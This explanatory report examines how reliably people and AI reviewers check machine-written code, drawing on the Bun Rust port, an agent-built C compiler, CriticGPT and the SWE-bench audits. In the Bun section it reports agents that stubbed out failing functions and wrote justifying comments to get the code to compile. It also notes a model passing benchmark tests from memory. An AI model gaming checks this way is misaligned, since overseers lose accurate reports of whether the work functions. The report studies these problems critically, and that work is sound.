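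Reviews became faster in two of the three groups of projects, which together make up 78% of the sample. But Zhong and colleagues measured speed in days per thousand lines, which makes reviews of large changes look faster. A two-day review of 100 lines counts as 20 days per thousand lines, while a two-day review of 1,000 lines counts as two. Agent reviews were associated with larger changes in the two groups where they were faster, and with smaller changes in the third, where they were not significantly faster. Some of the improvement is probably real, because fewer agent reviews took more than two days in the first two groups, and that measure doesn't depend on the size of the change.

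The researchers found no matching improvement in quality, which they measured by counting "review smells" rather than defects. Review smells are warning signs such as a change of more than 500 lines or a missing description. Across the periods when projects used AI reviewers, 69% to 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one smell, and most kinds of review involving AI had higher rates.

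Most of the difference came from one warning sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. This applied to 16% of pull requests with only human reviewers and 53% of those with agents. A project that installs one AI tool to review everything will automatically show this sign. Relying on one reviewer may well create shared blind spots, but the higher count doesn't show that reviewers missed more defects.

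An earlier study by the same group, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that an AI's comments are an equal replacement for a person's. In 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, developers adopted human reviewers' suggestions more often than those of AI agents, perhaps because the human suggestions were better or because a colleague is harder to ignore. *Who Pays the Review Cost* reports that the earlier study also found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. This fits with the longer review times at the company, though the number of rounds there did not change.

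### More code than releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools increased the amount of code developers wrote far more than the number of programs they finished. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through several generations of AI tools. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, the tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by about 50% and releases by 30%. The study also found a moderate increase in new apps on four app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. If developers were simply letting AI-written code through, the number of finished programs might have grown about as fast as the amount of code.

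IT Brew's news article *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports 741% more lines of code and 65% more pull requests, but just 20% more releases. These figures cover only agents that work alongside a developer in real time, and lines of code are a poor measure of work because an agent can write many of them for a small feature.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one can do little to make up for a shortage of the other. A standard economic formula shows how strong this limit is. Let A be the amount of AI effort and H the amount of human effort, with both starting at 1 and counting equally:

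Output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

If AI effort rises by 180% to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by at most 26%. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, so these figures are only rough.

Reviewing is one of these bottlenecks, but people also have to decide what to build, test it and prepare it for release. Many projects release on a fixed schedule, so a monthly release may contain more code than before. The gap between code and releases is therefore weak evidence that people are still checking carefully. It does suggest that a large share of AI-written code has not yet reached users, who would otherwise have found some of its defects.

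Quartz (2026) reports that the May 2026 version of the paper combined public GitHub records with internal Microsoft records. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells AI coding tools, though it has little to gain from a finding that most of the extra code does not lead to releases.

### What developers say about checking AI code

Developers use AI heavily, according to two surveys cited by He et al. In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, over 70% of developers reported using AI every day. Google's 2025 DORA report on software development put adoption at 90%. These figures don't measure how carefully the same developers check the results.

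GitLab surveyed 1,528 people who develop, secure or operate software, and IT Brew reports that 85% thought AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. GitLab has an interest in this answer because it sells tools for reviewing and validating code. But records from the companies in the Harvard study support the respondents' view, since pull requests took much longer to merge after the companies began using agents.

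In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, independent of any vendor, most respondents trusted AI-authored pull requests less at first but reported largely the same range of checks for them as for human ones. This agrees fairly well with what reviewers did at the company He and colleagues studied, where AI-authored changes got slightly more comments and longer reviews but were no more likely to get a human review.

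Developers' reports are less reliable on how well they checked the code, as the overconfident professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment showed. He et al. also cite early studies of AI code completion in which developers viewed the tools positively, although researchers measured little or no effect. Developers can see how long the review queue is, but not the defects they missed. Most also know they are supposed to read code before approving it, so asking whether they do is likely to produce flattering answers.

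Researchers could check some of these answers by asking developers about the last AI-written change they approved and comparing the replies with the project's records. Someone who claims to have read 2,000 lines carefully, but approved them four minutes after opening the pull request, has probably overstated how carefully they read. This comparison would test whether developers had spent enough time reading, but not whether they had found the defects.

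## Case reports of very large machine-written programs

Some machine-written programs are so large that nobody could have read them closely in the time they took to build. The best-documented example is Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript and TypeScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to port it to another programming language, keeping its behaviour the same. The second example is a compiler that a researcher at Anthropic had agents write from scratch.

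### The port of Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, which he had originally written in Zig, to Rust in 11 days. Zig programmers release memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes in Bun, which by 2026 was being downloaded over 22 million times a month. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time to convert all 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The work cost about $165,000, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company that makes Claude.

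The agents first translated each Zig file into a Rust file, following a guide that Sumner had worked out with Claude. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A person reading 400 lines an hour, the limit given in many guides based on SmartBear's study at Cisco, would need more than three hours to read what the agents wrote in one minute. None of the code worked at first. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests, until the whole test suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner then merged a pull request that added 1,009,272 lines.

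### How long it would take to read

At 400 lines an hour, reviewing the 535,496 lines of Zig source would take about 1,340 hours. To finish in 11 days, 122 reviewers would each need to manage one effective hour a day. The Zig source stands in here for the Rust output, which was larger. A user in the FreeBSD forums thread *AI and Rust triggers* counted 732,281 lines of Rust code around the time of the merge, excluding comments and blank lines.

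| Text to read | Lines | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zig source, without comments | 535,496 | 1,340 | 122 |
| Rust code, without comments or blanks | 732,281 | 1,830 | 167 |
| Every line the pull request added | 1,009,272 | 2,520 | 230 |

The evidence for the one-hour limit is weak, and a team of 21 could cover the Rust code if each reviewer read for eight hours a day. If Sumner had read alone for eight hours a day, he would have covered 35,200 lines, or about 5% of the code.

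Reading everything before the stable release would have been feasible, though. Bun 1.4 came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, and four people working full time could have read 732,281 lines in that time. At an assumed $100 an hour, this would have cost about $183,000, not much more than the computing. The harder problem is that the agents kept changing the code between the merge and the release.

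### What Sumner used instead of reading

The test suite was the main check. It is written in TypeScript and tests Bun from the outside, so it could run on the Rust version unchanged. On one Linux system, its 60,624 tests make about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests, and he confirmed himself that the tests were running.

Sumner had reason to check, because the agents had taken shortcuts earlier. When he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. AI reviewers would now reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped producing them within a few hours.

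Those reviewers were also copies of Claude. At least two of them examined each change, with instructions to assume the code was wrong and without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library but freed the memory before the library used it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

Sumner doesn't estimate how many defects the AI reviewers missed. In CR-Bench-v2, the strongest review agent found about a third of the known defects. Two such agents would together find 56% if their misses were independent, but two copies of the same model probably tend to miss the same defects. However, Sumner's reviewers had an advantage over those agents, because during the translation they could compare each Rust file with its Zig original.

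Sumner also went over the translation guide, monitored the agents' output, checked whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and read what he calls "a lot of the code" next to the Zig version. This reading was a form of sampling, but he doesn't report how many lines he read or how he chose them.

Even a proper random sample would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that someone reads 5,000 random lines, would recognise any defect, and finds none. If a fraction r of all lines were defective, the chance of this result would be:

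(1 − r)^5000

This falls to 5% when r is about 0.0006, or 0.6 defects per thousand lines. Finding no defects in the sample would therefore be consistent with up to about 440 defects in 732,281 lines. If the reader recognises only half of the defects, the limit is about 880.

### Defects that surfaced in Bun

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, which are things that had worked before the port and then broke. His team had fixed all of them, but each had got past the compiler, the tests and the AI reviewers. He attributes most of them to code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, as in this simplified example:

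```text
Zig:   assert(add_file(graph) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(graph) == expected)
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. The Zig line always runs, but Rust removes the second line from the version that users receive, so the file is not added. The feature worked on developers' test builds and failed for some users. A person comparing the Zig and Rust code would probably have approved this line, because it looks like a faithful translation.

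A different regression would have been easier to catch by reading the code. Bun stores its list of file names in blocks, and the agents had set the block size to 64 instead of 2,048. This cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A comment directly above the line that set the block size described the value as a placeholder.

Two weeks after the stable release, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) listed 202 fixed issues and marked at least 15 as regressions in version 1.4.0. Some network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. A command for deleting a folder and its contents failed, which affected packages such as Prisma's database client. Several of the regressions broke particular packages, so users of those packages probably found them.

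Sumner doesn't identify which of the 15 regressions came from the port, so it could be responsible for all or none of them. The release announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026), also covers fixes for over 2,900 issues, many new features and rewritten networking modules, any of which could have broken something. Ordinary development causes regressions too. A day later, *Bun v1.4.2* (2026) fixed two more, at least one of which version 1.4.1 had introduced. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, reports another 166 fixed issues in October, but such totals are even less informative because they include old bugs and differences from other software.

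The old version is also the fairest standard of comparison, and it had many defects. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Prisma, a company that runs Bun in production, provides some outside confirmation. In a test script for a known memory leak, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions on the old version, but peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions on the Rust version. The port very likely improved Bun's handling of memory, whatever its effect on the number of other defects.

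Since the merge, Sumner's team has also run 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to find failures. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests. It covers only the parts of Bun that interpret text. It is best at finding crashes and usually misses output that is wrong but looks normal.

### A C compiler checked against another compiler

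Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a smaller but more autonomous project from early 2026. Over two weeks, sixteen agents wrote a compiler for the C language, a program that turns C source code into instructions a computer can execute. The project cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of Rust and can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Reading it would take 250 hours, so 18 people reading for an hour a day could have read it all while the agents worked. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and doesn't report reading the code closely.

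Existing test suites were enough until the agents tried to compile Linux. Then they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. His program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tested the kernel again to narrow down where the fault was. Different agents could then work on faults in different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those took an additional search.

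The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites, but Carlini warns that it can't yet replace a real one. Its assembler and linker were still buggy, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. New features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked, even after he added automatic tests to prevent this. He published as the project was ending, so his account covers the faults that he and the agents ran into, not those users might have found later.

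Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools, later reviewed the code and, according to Willison (2026), was generally impressed. An expert can judge the design of 100,000 lines by reading parts of them, but finding the defects is a different task.

### Why a new product is harder to check

Both projects began with an unusually good way to check whether the new program behaved correctly. Anyone unsure what the new Bun should do with some input could run the old Bun on it. C has a published standard, decades of test programs, and other compilers to compare with.

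Most new products have nothing like this. Suppose a clinic asks for a booking system in which "patients can cancel free of charge within 24 hours". This could mean within 24 hours of booking, or up to 24 hours before the appointment, and there is no older program to check. If an agent writes both the code and the tests from that sentence, it can make the same mistake in both, and every test will pass. Someone who knows what the clinic wants has to notice the mistake, either by reading the tests or by using the product.

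A reference program doesn't guarantee correct behaviour either, because agents can copy its faults. The agents that ported Bun copied an error from the Zig code that made the program access one place past the end of a list. Nobody had run into the error until the smaller storage blocks made it reachable.

Version 1.4.1 corrected a more serious example. When Bun connected to a secure website, it could check the site's identity against a name the application supplied in a request header instead of the name in the web address. Sumner calls this an insecure default. A standard module in Node.js, the program Bun aims to replace, behaved the same way, so comparing Bun with that module would not have revealed the defect.

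### Whether to ship code that nobody has read

The best argument for shipping unread code is that reading it achieves little. Even if Bun's reviewers had done as well as the people in the experiments on short programs, they would have missed at least a third of Bun's defects after 1,830 hours of reading. They would also have had to keep reading as the code changed. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counts 15,800 commits (recorded changes) in one month from Bun's automated account, compared with 790 from Sumner. Looking at each automated commit for one minute would take 263 hours. The test suite can check every new version without taking anyone's time.

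Programmers also rely on a lot of code they have never read. Bun, for example, includes several large libraries written by other people, such as the database SQLite. Sumner writes that without the agents he would have kept the Zig version and gone on fixing its memory bugs one at a time, so a port that people had read carefully was never the realistic alternative.

Use by many people can also reveal defects. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, two months before the stable release, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code and concluded that the port was already running on millions of devices.

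The main reply is that tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to specify. Bun's 1.39 million checks didn't prevent the 19 regressions because nobody had written a test for those situations. Use by millions of people exposes many of the faults that tests miss, but mostly those that ordinary users run into, not security flaws like the one in the file-deletion function. Claude Code's uneventful switch is therefore good evidence that the port doesn't crash much, but weak evidence that it is secure. The comparison with SQLite is also imperfect, because SQLite's developers know its code well. Carlini, who used to test companies' software for security holes, says that programmers deploying software they have never personally verified is a real concern.

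This reply is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't show that people should read every line. Reviewers could read only the parts where the other checks are weakest. About 27,000 lines of Bun's Rust code are in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't fully check memory handling. At 400 lines an hour, one person could read them in about 68 hours, though checking them properly would also mean reading some of the surrounding code. These blocks make up about 4% of the code, so Piirainen's argument that their number suggests the port failed to deliver memory safety seems too strong. Still, an error in one of them can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses. Reviewers could also search for comments that call something temporary, which might have caught the wrong block size within minutes.

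A programmer who opposes the use of AI started Buz, a fork of Bun's old Zig code, some of which AI had also written. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig*, he considers it unrealistic to sort out about 600,000 lines by hand, so he plans to clean them up with AI tools and won't accept outside contributions until that is done.

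### Failures that nobody publishes

People who build a large program with AI are more likely to publish an account if the program works. Sumner didn't expect the port to succeed, and if it had failed, he could have deleted it and gone back to the Zig version. Suppose 20 teams try something similar, four succeed, and only those four write about it. Readers would see only successes, though the true success rate was 20%. Nobody knows how many such attempts there have been.

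Both accounts also come from Anthropic employees who were using the company's models. They are franker than advertising, since Sumner explains several regressions in detail and Carlini reports that earlier models could barely produce a working compiler. But each chose which faults to describe. The critics are not neutral either. Piirainen quotes a harsh verdict on Bun's older code from Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, the language Bun was abandoning.

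Bun's code and bug reports are public, so outsiders can check much of what Sumner claims. But companies have little reason to disclose that they shipped customers a program that no one had read and then had to repair it. To learn how often such projects succeed, researchers would have to register a group of them at the start and follow every one, including those their builders abandon.

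## How accurately people rate code for AI training

People who rate code for AI training usually see a single chatbot answer, which is tiny compared with Bun. The most direct evidence on how well they find defects comes from the 2024 OpenAI study by McAleese and colleagues. Its results are dated because the code came from ChatGPT when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model.

### Paid reviewers and seeded bugs

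The reviewers were contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Each read a question and ChatGPT's answer, to which another contractor had added a bug, then wrote a critique consisting of comments on passages in the answer. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could decline an example but did so only 4% of the time, typically because it was broken or not in English. The median critique took about 50 minutes.

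The contractors worked slowly. Answers in the study's training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. At an assumed ten tokens a line, an answer had about 40 lines, so the contractors covered roughly 50 lines an hour. The developers in Kemerer and Paulk's records were advised to stay below 200 lines an hour.

Even so, the contractors caught far fewer of the seeded bugs than two AI critics did. The critics were CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, and ordinary ChatGPT with instructions to write a critique. Other contractors scored each critique by reading a description of the bug and judging whether the critique mentioned it, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the critique.

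Contractors seeded bugs by editing ChatGPT's answers and describing each new fault as if they had caught it in code review. They then ran an AI critic on the code, which was supposed to miss the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this rule strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both critics and the research team. The natural bugs in the study were easier to find because a rater had already spotted each one in ordinary work.

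The rule still let through many bugs that a critic would usually catch. If a critic has an 80% chance of catching a bug on each attempt, the chance that it misses at least once in three attempts is:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

About half of such bugs would therefore qualify. The rule also selected bugs that AI critics tended to miss, which should have reduced the critics' lead over people. But CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained on bugs inserted in the same way. ChatGPT hadn't, so its lead over the contractors is more convincing.

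McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the contractors did worse, in order of importance. The contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge that a task required (of a particular Python library, for example), and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the bug, but also more likely to include invented bugs and nitpicks. The AI critics produced many more of both than people did, so part of the critics' lead may come from reporting more doubtful problems. Similarly, the developers in Edmundson and colleagues' experiment who found more vulnerabilities also reported more that didn't exist. Contractors may have left out some bugs that they suspected but weren't sure about.

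The result also applies to the raters OpenAI employed, not to the best available programmers. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform the models, but they describe the raters as representative of the experienced contractors who produced training data.

### Rating with an AI critic's help

In another part of the study, contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

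On bugs that ChatGPT had introduced and earlier raters had caught, contractors using CriticGPT wrote substantially more complete critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though contractors working alone produced the fewest. The contractors using CriticGPT therefore probably helped mainly by removing bad comments, not by finding bugs it had missed.

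Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing their source. They preferred critiques from assisted people to those from unaided people 60% of the time, and CriticGPT's critiques to those from unaided people 63% of the time. The margins of error for these figures overlap, so there is no sign that adding a person improved the critiques overall. A 60% preference is fairly modest, since 50% would mean no difference.

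More complete critiques don't necessarily make ratings more accurate. McAleese and colleagues mostly assumed they do, but also tested ratings directly. They collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to difficult competition problems, one that passed its tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder, and comments from an early version of the critic made no significant difference.

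These conditions were harsher than those for writing critiques, so the test probably understates how well the contractors could choose with more time and the ability to run code. The critic was also at a disadvantage because it got only one attempt at each critique, while the researchers had to sample ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to such hard problems.

Help from an AI critic can also introduce errors. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that raters sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about bugs the critic had invented. This is automation bias by commission, which Tufano and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4's reviews didn't test. McAleese and colleagues say that a critic may also make raters' mistakes more consistent, which could be worse for training than less consistent ones.

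### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on many ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Whenever it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that warranted a substantially lower rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

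The two percentages describe different groups of answers. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and these were probably worse than average. Whether the critic uncovered more problems overall depends on how often it reported one:

| Share of "flawless" answers the critic flagged | Share of all "flawless" answers with a confirmed problem |
|---|---|
| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 12% |
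| 75% | 18% |

When the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, it led people to serious problems in 6% of all answers, no more than second raters found without help. People found three times as many when it flagged three quarters. The critic may also have made up some of the problems that reviewers confirmed.

Most of the answers weren't code, so neither percentage is an error rate for code ratings. The test still gives reason to doubt that having two people rate everything would solve the problem. A second rater may agree with the first 94% of the time because the answers are good, or because both raters miss the same errors.

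### From short answers to whole repositories

The code in the study was short, and reviewers never had to work across several files or navigate a repository. McAleese and colleagues say that such short code doesn't represent the agents they expected in the future. They also didn't study bugs that are spread over many lines. Dunsmore's students had particular trouble with defects that depended on code elsewhere, so raters of larger programs would probably do worse than these contractors. OpenAI warned that when a task is extremely complex, even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge the answer correctly.

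*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. Its successor can search the whole repository and run code, which helped it find more serious issues and raise fewer false alarms. When OpenAI trains models to write code, it relies on automated checks that aim to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerate more false alarms than a tool for developers could.

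OpenAI still evaluates AI code reviewers against human judgments. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a smaller share of the known issues in code by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than in human-written code. This is some evidence that an AI reviewer has more trouble with machine-written code, but the test can't show whether people do too. The test also leaves out any defects that the earlier reviewer missed or that people wrongly dismissed.

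Developers' reactions to the reviewer's comments are ambiguous in the same way. They changed the code after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of comments on human-written ones. The comments on Codex's code may have been wrong more often, or developers may have understood that code less well and ignored good advice.

### Tests that people have checked

When automated tests supply the reward, people still have to judge whether the tests accept correct solutions and reject faulty ones. The best records of how well people do this come from SWE-bench, the benchmark from which METR took the patches it asked maintainers to review. SWE-bench is meant to measure models, but similar tests would have the same flaws if a developer used them as a reward.

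OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers experienced in Python screened 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. The developers weren't necessarily experts in the codebases, but they had time to become familiar with them.

Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 for two faults: a description too vague to work from, and tests that would reject valid solutions. One test, for example, required a warning with exact wording that the original developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI removed a problem if any of the three raters gave either fault a 2 or 3. It accepted losing some sound problems in order to be more confident in the rest.

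The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other faults ruled out 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI chose the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified from the roughly 540 that were left.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious flaws in at least 59.4% of 138 audited problems, or about 82 of the 500. The audit covered problems that OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported.

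In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

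The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 didn't solve them reliably. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so they are unusually common among problems that a model often fails. If the audit was right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16.4%) are flawed. The other 362 problems probably have fewer tests that are too strict, since o3 solved them reliably.

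Some of those 362 may still be unfair, because a model can pass an unfair test by remembering the original fix. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it knew about an option from the project's release notes. The tests required that option, but the task description didn't.

The audit also provides little evidence about tests that are too lenient, since a model that passes such a test doesn't appear among the failures. The developers who screened the problems in 2024 weren't asked to rate this fault separately, though they could report it in a comment. In training, lenient tests reward defective code. METR's maintainers rejected some patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests because they judged that the patches didn't fix the issue.

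The audit gives a rough idea of how well the original screening worked. For a flawed problem to survive, all three developers had to overlook the flaw or consider it minor. They removed about 1,160 problems and let through at least 82 flawed ones. Even if every removal was justified, the three-person panels found at most 93% of the flawed problems:

1,160 ÷ (1,160 + 82) = 0.93

If only half of the removals were justified, the limit is 88%. The panels may well have caught most of the flawed problems, but about one in six problems in the final benchmark was still flawed. The original set contained so many flawed problems that missing even a small share left a large number.

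### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks in the benchmark and flagged 286. Five experienced engineers then reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before reading the AI analysis. Separately, AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher made the final judgement. The engineers identified 249 broken tasks (34.1% of the 731), and the agent-assisted review identified 200 (27.4%).

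The filter covered every task, so the 30% is an estimate for the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%. But the engineers didn't review the 445 tasks it didn't flag, so the count leaves out any broken tasks among them.

The engineers and the agent-assisted review differed most on tests that cover too little, which let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers most often chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent-assisted review. Test coverage may be especially hard to judge because a reviewer has to think of the faulty solutions that would pass.

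Models also passed many of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on the benchmark was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, at least 10% must have been both broken and passed:

80.3% + 30% − 100% = 10.3%

Some of those solutions may have been correct, and others may have met an unstated requirement by luck or from memory. Some were probably incomplete where the tests covered too little. A reward based only on the test result would be the same for all of them.

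Both audits show that human checking doesn't make tests reliable enough to determine whether a solution is correct. They don't measure how often rewards are wrong, because a flawed test can still give the right result for a particular solution. For example, a test that accepts incomplete work gives the right result when the work is complete.

### How often expert raters agree

For larger pieces of work, researchers have more often measured whether raters agree with each other than whether they are right. In *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), engineers judged coding agents' attempts at realistic tasks. Most of the benchmark's tasks come from companies' private codebases, one of which has about 250,000 lines. The engineers judged each attempt against a list of specific criteria, covering matters such as whether the code works and whether the agent reported its work truthfully.

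On five tasks, a second engineer repeated the judgements without seeing the first engineer's. The two engineers agreed on 85% of 293 verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 92%. When they had to pick the better of two attempts, they chose the same one in 14 of 15 pairs.

This is encouraging for human ratings of long tasks, but five tasks is a very small sample. Both engineers also saw the verdict of three AI graders whenever it was unanimous, which probably raised the agreement. The study comes from Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits if people trust expert ratings.

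Agreement on single criteria can also hide disagreement about whether to approve the whole attempt. An attempt passes this benchmark only if it meets every essential criterion, and a task has about six of these on average. Suppose that one engineer passes an attempt on all six, and that a second has an 85% chance of agreeing with each verdict, independently. The chance that the second engineer also approves the attempt is:

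0.85⁶ = 0.38

The true figure is probably higher, since engineers who agree on one criterion are likely to agree on others for the same attempt. Even so, a modest rate of disagreement about details can produce frequent disagreement about approval.

Experts agreed less when they classified review comments. In *CR-Bench-v2*, three people sorted 60 comments into those that identified the known bug, those that made some other valid suggestion, and noise. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

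In *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026), two raters judged whether 25 pull requests contained suitable evidence that someone had checked the change. Their agreement was 0.154, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were judging evidence of checking, not looking for defects, but raters of an agent's work face a similar question when they decide how far to trust its tests.

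Raters seem to agree more on narrower questions. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed more when they had a description of a bug. The engineers in the sudo L7 study, by contrast, almost always preferred the same attempt, perhaps because attempts at long tasks differ more obviously than critiques of the same short answer.

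AI developers can therefore make ratings more consistent by asking about specific faults, but this only helps raters find the kinds of faults that the person writing the criteria thought of. For example, the criterion "the function must reject paths that lead outside the folder" would help a rater catch the flaw in the file-deletion function from the start of this reference.

The disagreement rate also gives only a minimum for how often raters are wrong. If two engineers disagree on 15% of verdicts, at least one is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 7.5%. It could be much higher, because raters can agree on a wrong answer. All 41 of Dunsmore's students overlooked the faulty loop, so any two of them would have agreed about it.

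## How missed defects become wrong rewards

When a rater overlooks a defect, the code gets a higher reward than it should, and training makes the model more likely to write similar code. The harm depends on how many defects the code contains, how often raters miss them, and whether different raters miss the same ones. Nobody has measured all three for large machine-written programs, so the calculations below use invented inputs to show how they are connected.

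### What an approval is worth

Suppose that programs of a certain length contain m serious defects on average, and that the number of defects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, unrelated events. A reviewer finds each defect with probability p, independently of the others, never raises a false alarm, and approves the program if they find none.

The number of defects that the reviewer misses then also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of (1 − p)m. A Poisson count with mean x is zero with probability e^(−x), so the chance that an approved program still has at least one defect is:

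1 − e^(−(1 − p)m)

With one serious defect per thousand lines and p = 0.5, this is about 10% for a 200-line program and 63% for a 2,000-line program. The table also includes a longer program and related figures.

| Lines | Programs with a defect | Programs approved | Approved programs that have a defect | Defective programs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 90% | 10% | 48% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 37% | 63% | 27% |
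| 5,000 | 99% | 8% | 92% | 8% |

The rate of one defect per thousand lines is an assumption, and a detection rate of 50% is probably optimistic for someone reading thousands of lines in limited time. If the reader found only 25% of defects, an approved program of 2,000 lines would have a 78% chance of containing a defect.

The right-hand column shows that reviewers approve a smaller share of defective programs when the programs are large. They approve only 8% of the defective 5,000-line programs, compared with 48% of the defective 200-line ones, because a large defective program gives them many chances to find something wrong. Even a reviewer who raised some false alarms would also seldom be wrong to reject a 5,000-line program, since nearly all of them have a defect.

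Approval becomes weaker evidence that a program is sound as the program gets longer. If a model made 10,000 attempts at a 5,000-line program, about 67 would be free of serious defects. At p = 0.5, the reviewer would approve all 67, along with about 754 defective ones. A developer who rewarded every approved attempt would reward about 11 defective programs for each sound one. For approval of 2,000 lines to be as trustworthy as approval of 200 lines at p = 0.5, the reviewer would have to find 95% of the defects in the longer program.

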